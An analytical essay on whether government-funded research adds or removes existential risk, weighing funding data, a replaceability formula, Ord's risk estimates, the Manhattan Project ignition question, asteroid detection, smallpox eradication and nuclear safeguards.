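# Does Government Research Raise or Lower Existential Risk from Technology?

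## How the question arose and what it asks

Governments pay for a large share of the world's research. Their funding produced nuclear weapons, the first technology able to destroy civilisation. It also pays for telescopes that track asteroids, laboratories that look for new diseases, and methods for checking that nuclear material has not been stolen or diverted. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about it disagree on whether government research adds more risk than it removes, and on whether slowing some of that research, especially military AI, would make anyone safer.

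Both disagreements appear in a short exchange from October 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, AI and the long-term future. Parts of the US government had shut down because Congress had not agreed on funding, and the Treasury was days away from the legal limit on its borrowing. A user called bokov asked how people should prepare for a default. Bokov considered a default an indirect existential risk because it might set off a recession, which would slow the research and philanthropy aimed at preventing larger catastrophes. *All of bokov's Comments + Replies* contains the reasoning behind this worry, which is that technology keeps giving humanity more time, and that this is a reason to put more money into research and development.

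A commenter argued the opposite of what the poster had claimed. The commenter said the shutdown would not slow the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a private organisation that works on making advanced AI safe, but might well slow military researchers developing AI. The commenter said much the same about dangerous nanotechnology and then generalised: "Government research produces a lot more existential risk than it solves."

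Someone asked for data on what existential risks the US medical research, space and disease control agencies produce, and the commenter offered a few examples, mostly from biology. On whether anyone could forecast if a dangerous breakthrough would come from a government lab, a company or a charity, the commenter saw little point in separating them, since companies can apply what a government lab discovers. The questioner took this as agreement that an across-the-board cut to federal research would be a bad idea. The commenter had not agreed to that, still expected the average research result to raise the risk, and added that the word "desirable" had never come up. The two then dropped the subject as off topic. Congress reached a deal, and bokov went back to deciding whether to buy silver.

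The commenter claimed that government-funded research as a whole creates more danger than protection, and that slowing military AI and some nanotechnology would reduce risk. Either claim could be true without the other. Government research might be protective overall, because of work such as disease surveillance, even if military AI research is dangerous and worth slowing. Or government research might be as harmful overall as the commenter thought, but a slowdown might still achieve nothing because a rival state continues the work or because protective research is cut first.

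### Where existential risk begins

Neither a US default nor a recession is an existential risk under the definition above. bokov used the term loosely, even calling a global recession a "personal existential risk" for people who live through it. The collapse of civilisation is harder to classify, and LessWrong users argued about it that same month in the comments on bokov's *Blind Spot* (2013), a follow-up post on overpopulation. One commenter said a population crash doesn't count because humanity survives it, though smaller and poorer. Another wanted to count anything that threatens collapse, and guessed that a complete collapse in the next 50 years would have roughly a 25% chance of ending in extinction. bokov thought each collapse leaves fewer easily mined resources for rebuilding, so a few in a row could leave people permanently unable to recover.

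Under the definition, a collapse counts toward existential risk only to the extent that people never recover from it. If the 25% guess is right, a program that makes collapse one percentage point more likely adds a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk, plus some risk that survivors never rebuild. A reader who thinks recovery is nearly certain will conclude that the same program adds almost no existential risk.

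### Funding, security programs and control

"Government research" covers any research that a state pays for, whether its own laboratories, a university or a company does the work. People arguing about it tend to conflate civilian research funding, national security programs and state control of a technology.

A national security program is research or development that a state runs or funds for military, intelligence or defence purposes. Civilian funding pays for fields such as medicine, basic physics and energy. In the United States the two are of similar size. National defence accounted for 53% of the $199 billion that the government budgeted for research and research facilities in fiscal year 2024, and health came next with 24%, according to *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) from NCSES, the federal agency that compiles science statistics. In 1960 defence took about four-fifths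 of the total, according to NCSES's *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*.

The defence label is a poor guide to danger, though. The 2024 defence figure includes $5.0 billion for nuclear weapons activities, but also $433 million for nonproliferation, the work of stopping such weapons from spreading. It includes $8.7 billion for the Missile Defense Agency, which some readers will see as protective and others as provocative. Defence funds only about 6% of federal basic research, while health funds half. Someone who mainly fears unforeseen discoveries is therefore, in effect, worried about the civilian budget.

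Nobody sorts this money by its effect on existential risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* lists benefits to national defence, public health, public safety and similar goals as the usual reasons for federal support. To find out how much goes to protective research (research to prevent, detect or limit a catastrophe), an analyst has to judge each program individually.

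State control is separate from funding. *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, recounts how the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies by contract during the Second World War and left the scientists to run their own work. That office ran the atomic program until the Army took it over in 1942. Public money paid for the bomb before and after the handover, but the Army now gave the orders. A state can also use licences or export bans to control a technology it never paid for. Someone can therefore want less public money in AI and more public control over it, or the reverse. Control may carry its own dangers. The LessWrong essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that giving a global government the power to suppress dangerous technologies would probably raise existential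 risk.

### Who pays for research now

The US government was once the main funder of American research and is now a distant second. Federal funding peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964 and had fallen to 0.63% by 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). Business funding stayed below 1% of GDP through the 1960s and reached 2.54% in 2024. Businesses have been the largest funder since 1980. In 2023 they provided 75% of funding and the federal government provided 18%, according to the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025).

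The federal share shrank mostly because companies' research spending grew so fast. Adjusted for inflation, the federal government spent slightly more on research in 2023 than in 2012. It was also still the largest single funder of basic research, which is done to gain new knowledge with no particular application in view, although its share of that funding fell from 52% in 2012 to 41% in 2023, according to the National Science Board.

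Companies now spend heavily on both technologies the commenter named. American companies spent $65 billion on AI research and $39 billion on nanotechnology in 2023, according to NCSES's *Executive Summary* of its 2026 indicators. That one year of nanotechnology spending is nearly as much as the federal government's National Nanotechnology Initiative has received since 2001, which NCSES puts at a little over $45 billion. But most of the corporate nanotechnology money goes into making computer chips. It has little to do with molecular manufacturing, the proposed use of programmable nanoscale machines to build products atom by atom, which is the source of the fear of runaway nanobots.

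The question depends on who would have paid for government research if the government hadn't. These shares record only who paid, so they can't establish that companies would do all of it anyway and that government research therefore hardly matters any more.

### The accounting

For a single program, the sum looks like this:

*Net effect on risk = (risk of the technology × chance that nobody else would have built it) − (protection that nobody else would have supplied)*

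A positive result means the program makes existential catastrophe more likely. Replaceability is the chance that someone else would have produced the same result at about the same time without government funding, so the chance that nobody else would have built the technology is one minus its replaceability.

In an invented example, a government program develops a technology that carries a 2% risk of existential catastrophe. The technology is 90% replaceable, so the program is responsible for a tenth of that risk, or 0.2 percentage points. The program also pays for protective work that nobody else would have done, which removes 0.3 points of risk. On net, the program lowers risk by 0.1 points.

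Now suppose that replaceability is 80% instead. The program adds 2% × 0.20 = 0.4 points of risk and the protection still removes 0.3, so the program raises risk by 0.1 points overall. At 85%, the program adds 2% × 0.15 = 0.3 points, which is as much as the protection removes. Below that level the program raises risk, and above it the program lowers risk. The technology is equally dangerous in both versions, and the protection is equally good. Only the guess about what other people would have done is different, and two sensible people could easily disagree by that much.

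The result is equally sensitive to the protection estimate. The 0.3 points count only protection that charities, companies or other governments would not have supplied. If a foundation would have done two-thirds of the protective work, the government's contribution falls to 0.1 points, and the program raises risk even at 90% replaceability.

"Nobody else" has to include other states. China overtook the United States in 2024 as the largest performer of research, with an estimated 30% of the world total against 29%, according to NCSES. A technology that no American company would develop may still be highly replaceable if a Chinese laboratory is a year behind.

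Estimates of replaceability based on current conditions can also be misleading, because public research often raises private research spending instead of displacing it, an effect economists call crowding in. The National Science Board notes that government-funded work in universities and federal laboratories benefits corporate research in the life sciences. A company that looks ready to replace a government program may exist only because of an earlier government program. The commenter's remark that companies apply what government labs discover is another reason not to assume that companies would have done their current work regardless.

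### Totals and margins

The formula gives the effect of a whole program compared with no program, but a legislature is almost always deciding whether to spend somewhat more or somewhat less. The effect of that change in spending, the marginal effect, can have the opposite sign from the average effect.

In the invented program, three different decisions would all count as "cuts to government research", but they would affect risk differently. Abolishing the whole program would be a mistake, because overall it lowers risk by 0.1 points. Cancelling only the dangerous technology would be better than keeping everything, because it would leave protective work that lowers risk by 0.3 points. Cancelling only the protective work would leave a program that raises risk by 0.2 points.

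Actual cuts rarely fall evenly across fields. The White House's proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 would have reduced federal research funding by about $35 billion from the preliminary 2025 level, with only $3.3 billion of that coming from national defence, according to NCSES's tables. Health research would have lost 36% of its funding and energy research 67%. Spending inside the government's own laboratories had already shifted toward defence in fiscal year 2025, rising 16% in Defense Department facilities and falling 14% in civilian ones, according to NCSES's *R&D Performance within Department of Defense Facilities Increased 16%* (2026). If the danger comes from military AI, most of a cut like the one proposed would fall on other research.

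Similarly, the record since 1945 is evidence about what governments tend to produce, but it doesn't settle the value of the next billion dollars of research. Suppose the commenter was right about the total, because nuclear weapons outweigh everything else governments have ever paid for. Defunding research next year still wouldn't make those weapons go away. Next year's budget might consist largely of work that makes them safer, or it might equally contain something worse.

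### Delay and prevention

The formula also treats a technology as something that either arrives or doesn't. More often, government funding changes when it arrives, and whether a delay reduces risk depends on what happens in the meantime.

In another invented case, a weapon carries a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe in each year between its invention and the arrival of a good defence, which will come in 2060 whatever anyone does. If a government program produces the weapon in 2040, the world faces this risk for twenty years, for a total of about 2%. Without the program, someone else builds it in 2050, and the total is about 1%. The program adds about one percentage point of risk, even though someone would have built the weapon anyway.

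Suppose instead that nobody can develop the defence until there is a weapon to study, and that the work then takes twenty years. The dangerous period lasts twenty years whether it starts in 2040 or 2050, and the total risk is about 2 points either way. The delay benefits the people alive during those ten extra years of safety, but it doesn't change the odds of surviving the dangerous period.

In the 2013 exchange, bokov feared that a recession would delay protective work, while the commenter expected the shutdown to delay dangerous work. The shutdown may have interrupted research only slightly, since researchers with federal awards can generally keep working through a lapse in funding, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *State & Local Innovation*. And a pause that delays every project by the same few weeks does not change the order in which dangers and defences arrive.

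## The case that government research adds more risk than it removes

The commenter who replied to bokov's *US default as a risk to mitigate* needed only one sentence to condemn government research, and defended the claim in a few more. Written out, the argument goes:

1. Nearly all existential risk comes from technology, and very little comes from nature.
2. States founded the gravest technologies so far.
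3. Breakthroughs have effects that nobody forecasts, and a few of those effects could be catastrophic.
4. So the average result of government research raises existential risk.

### How little of the risk is natural

The claim about nature has the best support. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, start from how long humans have already lasted, which is about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of getting this far would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. So the natural risk is probably lower than that. *Homo erectus*, a close ancestor, lasted about 18,000 centuries, and a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century would have given it only a 2.7% chance of doing so. (Beckstead and Ord put both chances under 2%, a slip that makes no difference to the argument.)

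Survivors can only observe a record of their own survival, which weakens the inference from our species' history to a low natural extinction risk. Evidence from other species is less affected by this problem, and the median mammal species lasts about 2.2 million years.

Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, so they have no comparable record. Beckstead and Ord recall that President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Just one such crisis per century, with a one in three chance of war and a 1% chance that the war would permanently end humanity's prospects, would create a risk of 1 in 300 per century. That is above the 1 in 500 ceiling on natural risk.

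Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated most of the known existential risks in the book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord guessed that the total risk over the next hundred years was about 1 in 6, and that the risk from natural causes was about 1 in 10,000. In the 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said whether four of the risks had risen or fallen, but gave no new figures because none had changed very much.

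| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Direction by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human aims | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 | Not revisited |

These estimates are one person's judgements. Ord meant them to show only "the right order of magnitude", a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* repeats. But 1 in 6 is more than a thousand times higher than 1 in 10,000, so the conclusion would stand even if the human-made figure were far too high.

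If that's right, research that protects against natural risks can do only limited good. Perfect protection against every asteroid, supervolcano and natural plague would remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, a tenth of the risk Ord assigns to nuclear war. Governments' protective research must also reduce human-made risks to make up for the dangers governments have created.

Before modern technology, humanity faced only natural existential risk. Ord thinks it now faces over a thousand times as much, even after accounting for whatever protection research has supplied. This suggests that research has, on balance, raised existential risk. It has also made life far better in other ways. Beckstead and Ord point out that British incomes have grown more than sevenfold in 150 years and life expectancy has doubled. Those figures already include the harm from every industrial accident, but no such record could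 include human extinction, because nobody would survive to compile it.

### Weapons and surprises

Most of the evidence against governments in particular comes from nuclear weapons. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that the United States spent about $15 million on atomic research in the first three years of its program and about $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak the program employed about one in every thousand Americans. It's hard to imagine a company spending and hiring on this scale, or finding a market for a hydrogen bomb. Some of the government's own advisers opposed that weapon. Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst who wrote a history of American nuclear planning, told The Real News Network that the physicist Enrico Fermi signed a report calling it evil in itself. President Truman went ahead with it anyway, and Fermi worked on it.

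The discoveries that led to the atomic bomb surprised nearly all the experts, even though H. G. Wells had already written about atomic weapons in a novel. Ord recounts that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of atomic power in a lecture one day before Leo Szilard, who had read Wells's novel, thought of the chain reaction that makes it possible. Physicists then spent four years splitting uranium atoms without realising it. In 2001, Australian researchers modified mousepox, which doesn't normally kill mice, and accidentally gave it a 60% fatality rate even in mice that were immune to the original virus.

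*Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of humanity drawing inventions from an urn of balls. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (harmful but bearable), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that invents it. Sundaram also discusses the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to control early on, when people know least about its effects.

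Draws from an urn like this can add risk on average even though almost all of them are harmless. If 999 out of 1,000 research results have no effect on existential risk and one adds 0.1 percentage points, the average result adds 0.0001 points. But if one of those 999 is instead a new kind of vaccine that removes 0.2 points, the average result lowers risk. The urn is a good reason to expect surprises, but it isn't a reason to expect the bad ones to outweigh the good ones. For that, the argument has to rely on history, in which total risk went up.

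When the questioner asked what existential risks the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NASA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) produce, the commenter began with the Amish, whose low-tech way of life creates hardly any. Then came the examples:

- NASA would probably be interested in building nanobots.
- The NIH funds bioengineering, and someone who could simulate how proteins fold might use that to build a nanobot.
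- NIH research makes gene synthesis cheaper, so more people can make organisms that might damage ecosystems.
- The anthrax in the US anthrax attacks came from a government laboratory.
- The CDC still keeps a sample of smallpox.

This is weak evidence of existential risk. The anthrax and smallpox examples are biosecurity failures, and neither shows a route to extinction. A damaged ecosystem usually wouldn't count as an existential risk either. A company, Google DeepMind, solved protein folding, and Ord sees no direct effect on existential risk from that. The commenter didn't put much weight on the list, though, and said that concrete risks weren't the point because breakthrough research tends to bring up things people don't forecast. This is a fair reply, but it also makes the claim very hard to test, because nobody can check dangers that haven't been identified yet.

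### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In one case, government scientists foresaw a possible extinction risk. In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. They were discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release even more energy. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If it could, and each reaction set off more, the fire might spread around the world.

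Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Even so, the two men decided to press ahead while they tried to measure the risk, because they feared a German bomb, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. (Nautilus dates the trip to 1943, but the other accounts put it in 1942.)

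Hans Bethe, who would head the bomb project's theory division, checked Teller's idea. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the physics. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely get close enough to fuse, even in a nuclear fireball. Hot air also loses energy because its electrons give off x-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The burning can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the x-rays carry it away.

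Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote this up in a secret report in 1946. They calculated a ratio:

*Safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production*

If the safety factor stays above 1, the fusion reaction dies out. To be cautious, the report overestimated the chance of fusion by basing it on the physical size of the nuclei. The safety factor still stayed above 1, although the margin shrank at higher temperatures. The report concluded that reaching dangerous temperatures would take bombs far larger than any then under consideration, but it called for further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, some of whom didn't know why the measurements were wanted, measured the reactions and found that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed.

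The bomb was never going to ignite the atmosphere, but it's less clear how sure anyone could have been of that in July 1945, when the project tested its first bomb in the New Mexico desert. Bethe told Horgan that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test. But Wiescher and Langanke note that nobody had yet measured the relevant reactions, so the scientists could not call ignition impossible. The odds given in a popular story aren't worth relying on. They come from a 1959 magazine interview with Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck, and retellings differ. Horgan reports slightly less than one in three million, while Nautilus reports a limit of three in one million, about nine times as high. Bethe said Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was no such probability. Nautilus doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotes match Compton's memoir almost word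 for word.

Ord worries instead that good physicists make mistakes. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, whose designers assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute no energy. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. If 1% of proofs that a disaster is impossible contain a serious error, and the chance of disaster is 1% when they do, then a single experiment that relies on such a proof carries a 1 in 10,000 risk. That equals Ord's estimate of the natural risk over a whole century.

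I think Bethe's side has a decent answer to this. The Castle Bravo designers were predicting a particular yield, whereas the 1946 calculation deliberately overstated the danger, which left a margin for many small errors. But that margin would not cover the omission of an important reaction, which was the mistake at Castle Bravo.

A few scientists and their superiors inside the program decided to go ahead. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside could check the calculation, and Ord remarks that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review. Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the matter with civilian leaders. In Germany, it reached Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg wouldn't say for certain that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was not pleased. Ellsberg agreed with an interviewer that Hitler had refused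 a risk the Americans accepted. Nautilus gives a more mundane explanation, that German scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

So a state went ahead with something that some of its own scientists had thought might risk extinction, and it did so without asking anyone else. That is a serious argument against secret weapons programs, but it applies less strongly to government research in general. In 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, also a US government laboratory, might destroy the Earth. Brookhaven commissioned a review of the disaster scenarios and published it.

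### Government money for safety research

Suppose a government tried to make amends by paying for research on safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, thinks even this could do harm. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, should support AI safety, Habryka gave what he called a very rough outline of the reasons:

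- AI safety already had so much money that even a large NSF contribution wouldn't increase the total by much.
- Habryka had talked to several people in the field who had taken NSF or other government money, and thought they had regretted it every time. They found that it distorted the quality and direction of their research.
- Government funders had derailed whole fields by changing what researchers had an incentive to do. Habryka's main example was nanotechnology.
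- NSF involvement would attract hostile people who would distract and disrupt the field.
- Prestigious work on the dangers of AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) might make an arms race to build it more likely.

The point about existing money shows only that a grant would do little good. The regretted grants are more worrying, but Habryka named no grantees, and people with complaints may have been more likely to bring them up with him. Habryka was openly unsure about the arms race, and the example was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI by Bostrom, then an Oxford philosopher. If a philosopher's book can start a race, the danger comes from drawing attention to powerful AI, and a private foundation that funds prestigious work would create the same danger.

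The nanotechnology example counts against the commenter's argument, because if government money derailed nanotechnology, it slowed one of the technologies the commenter feared most. More generally, a funder that ruins the fields it pays for will ruin dangerous research as well as safety research. Habryka's objection is a good reason not to expect much from government safety grants, but it is hard to combine with the commenter's argument, which requires government research to be effective.

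### How much of the case holds up

The argument from human-made risk is strong, but it applies to technology in general. The commenter compared government researchers with the Amish and declined to treat companies separately, though companies are the comparison that matters. To conclude that government research raises risk more than other research would, someone has to show that public funding makes research especially dangerous.

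I think the evidence shows that government weapons programs add more risk than they remove. They aim at destruction, often work in secret, and build things that no private customer would buy. None of that is true of most medical research at the NIH. That research could still lead to dangerous discoveries that no one foresaw, but this is just as much a reason to worry about a drug company's research.

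Ord's estimates also weaken the historical charge. Nuclear war, the clearest case of a danger that a state created, makes up less than 1% of his total existential risk for the coming century, while AI makes up about 60%. In 2024, Ord said that AI had become more dangerous mainly because of a race between large companies, and he counted government involvement among the improvements. The commenter could reply that those companies are applying what government laboratories discovered. And a reader who thinks a nuclear war could leave civilisation permanently ruined will put the risk much higher than Ord's 1 in 1,000.

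If all we know about a new project is that it's research, the history is a reason for mild suspicion, but we usually know more. Ord singles out better indoor air and the genetic sequencing of samples to spot new diseases as work that systematically helps defence rather than offence, so the development of the hydrogen bomb is a poor reason to oppose a grant for air filters.

The commenter's claim was also a comparison, and the commenter never estimated how much risk government research removes.

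## The case that government research removes more risk than it adds

Economists call protection from a global catastrophe a public good because it reaches people who haven't paid for it, and protecting one more person costs nothing extra. A company that deflected an asteroid would save everyone, whether or not they had paid, so hardly anyone would pay. The same goes for spotting a new virus early or keeping stolen uranium off the black market. Companies therefore supply much less of this protection than people would pay for if they couldn't get it free. Governments can supply the rest because they can tax everyone who benefits.

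If governments didn't do protective research such as asteroid defence, others would be unlikely to do it, so governments deserve most of the credit for it. By the same reasoning, they deserve most of the blame for weapons programs that others would be unlikely to run.

Governments also have a version of the companies' problem. An asteroid survey that Americans pay for protects Brazilians too, so every country has some reason to let others pay. The public goods argument therefore implies that governments will supply some protection, but too little.

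### What protection is worth

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it ignores future generations. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method US agencies apply to road safety and pollution rules.

A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, combined with his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war, give a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

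Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, stronger nuclear safeguards and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction as follows:

1. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
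2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life saved in this way is $7 million, which makes the total $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes ten years after the spending, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

That is still well above the cost, and about 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. At the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than twenty times the cost.

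The weak point is Shulman and Thornley's estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This means that, across a huge number of imagined worlds like ours, it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. If the true figure is one in two thousand, the package fails their cautious test, although it still passes with the higher value per life and the lower discount rate.

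Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which about $300 billion is for biology and at most $10 billion is for AI. Their result therefore depends mainly on how well biological protection works and whether research into it creates hazards of its own. The result also concerns extra spending, whereas the 2013 commenter was judging the research that governments actually do. If Shulman and Thornley are right that the United States seriously underspends, its spending so far may not have bought much protection.

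### Asteroids

NASA's search for asteroids has unusually clear results. In 2005 Congress told the agency to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. Congress didn't say where the money would come from, and the search stalled for years, according to Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). The budget later grew. NASA had found 24% of the estimated total by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The search program had a budget of $41 million in fiscal year 2025, and the office above it had one full-time civil servant.

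NASA missed the deadline because its telescopes weren't sensitive enough to spot so many faint objects, as Mainzer, the lead scientist for the upcoming NEO Surveyor telescope, told Congress. NEO Surveyor will search from space for the heat asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones and ones approaching from the direction of the Sun. Its estimated cost has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. It should launch in late 2027, according to *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*, and Mainzer expects NASA to reach 90% within 10 to 12 years of its deployment.

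Finding a dangerous asteroid is useful only if someone can do something about it. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and cut the time it takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour, when 73 seconds would have counted as a success. But nobody has a spacecraft ready to do the same to an asteroid heading for Earth, and The Washington Times (2026) describes a continuing gap in readiness.

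Very little of this would have happened without the government. NASA-funded projects have found over 98% of known near-Earth objects, according to Busiek, who writes for the University of California. The B612 Foundation, a charity, announced a private space telescope to find asteroids in 2012, but gave up after failing to raise the roughly $450 million it needed.

But the existential risk from asteroids was tiny to begin with. Dagle reports in *NASA's Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut* that astronomers had located nearly all of the roughly 1,000 hazardous asteroids more than 1 kilometre across by 2010. Dagle says an impact by one of these would probably cause extinction, which seems too strong, because the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about ten times as wide and so had around a thousand times the mass.

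In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across at 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only 1 in 120,000 in the next one, because astronomers now know where most of these asteroids are going. Most of that drop comes from learning that the asteroids they found were never going to hit Earth in the next century, not from making an impact less likely. The search still protected people, because there might have been time to deflect an asteroid if one had been on course.

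Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deflection would have worked half the time and that 1 in 100 such impacts would have permanently ended humanity's prospects. The search then removed a risk of about 1 in 1.2 million per century. Ord's estimate of the existential risk that remains from all asteroids and comets is about 1 in a million. The search is still good value for $41 million a year, particularly since smaller asteroids can destroy cities. But a program that cut Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics by one part in 40,000 would reduce existential risk by the same amount.

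### Smallpox and vaccines

The commenter's list of dangers included the smallpox sample at the CDC, but a CDC doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the World Health Organization campaign that wiped out the disease. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught its main form, and around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The campaign began in earnest in 1967 and cost about $300 million, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Governments paid for most of it, though two of its best tools came from outside government. The Lister Institute, a British charity, worked out how to mass-produce a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive tropical heat, and the company Wyeth invented a forked needle that allowed the same supply to vaccinate more people.

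Few government programs have saved as many lives as cheaply as smallpox eradication. But humanity had survived smallpox for many centuries, so eradicating it removed very little existential risk. It may even have added some, because countries stopped vaccinating and most people now have no immunity if someone releases the virus deliberately. The Soviet Union gave the campaign more than a billion doses of vaccine, and also secretly produced smallpox as a weapon.

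Vaccine research has more bearing on existential risk because some of it can help against diseases that don't exist yet. Before 2020, scientists at the NIH and several universities had worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna and Pfizer both used the method in their COVID-19 vaccines, and the first volunteer received Moderna's about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Companies did much of the remaining work. Pfizer turned down US development money, although its partner BioNTech accepted up to €375 million from the German government. But the public research mattered most before the pandemic, when a coronavirus vaccine had almost no paying customers.

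Shulman and Thornley use COVID-19 to show that their argument doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented events. They cite an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than their pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics this bad have come about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five of them to lower the chance that much.

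This is the strongest part of their case, but it's about ordinary pandemics. Britain and the United States authorised their first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. An engineered virus capable of ending civilisation might not leave that much time.

### Nuclear material and weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left behind tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and hundreds of tonnes of weapons material, some of it poorly guarded. That year the US Congress made up to $400 million of the defence budget available to help secure and dismantle them, in a program that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had proposed. By the end of 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the warheads on their territory to Russia, and the program eventually helped to deactivate more than 7,000 warheads. Under a separate deal, Russia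 diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations.

Most of this work involved fences, trains and cutting up missiles, so only a little of it counts as research, but one part clearly does. From 1994, the United States, the European Union and Japan paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Shulman and Thornley list paying researchers large salaries to do other things among the policies that could be extremely costly to people alive today, but governments have already done it on a modest scale.

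It is easy to count the uranium but hard to tell whether the program prevented any catastrophes. Thieves did get some material. In December 1994 police in Prague found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a parked car, about a tenth of what international inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb since then, which might mean the program worked or that few terrorists could ever have built one. Even a successful attack would fall far short of an existential catastrophe unless it started a war.

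Safety devices on the weapons also matter mainly because an accident or a rogue officer might start a war. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had stopped one of them from exploding. The US weapons laboratories later developed coded locks, called permissive action links, which prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon. They also designed barriers that keep stray electricity out of the firing system, and parts that fail early in a fire so that the weapon is disabled before the barriers fail. Since 1968 the US standard for new designs has required that an accident have less than a one in a million chance of causing a nuclear explosion.

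Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5% and the existential risk from it at 1 in 1,000, which implies that about one such war in fifty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. If better locks and better-guarded material lower the chance of war by half a percentage point over the century, they remove an existential risk of roughly 1 in 10,000, as large as the total existential risk from natural causes. A half-point reduction is plausible given the number of accidents and false alarms since 1945, but nobody has measured it.

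Governments seem to deserve no credit for reducing risk through nuclear weapons research since 1945 as a whole, because they built the weapons and locks remove only part of the danger. But cutting next year's safety work would leave the same weapons with worse locks. For a decision about next year's budget, safety research is therefore as protective as an asteroid survey, and on Ord's estimates it addresses a risk about a thousand times as large.

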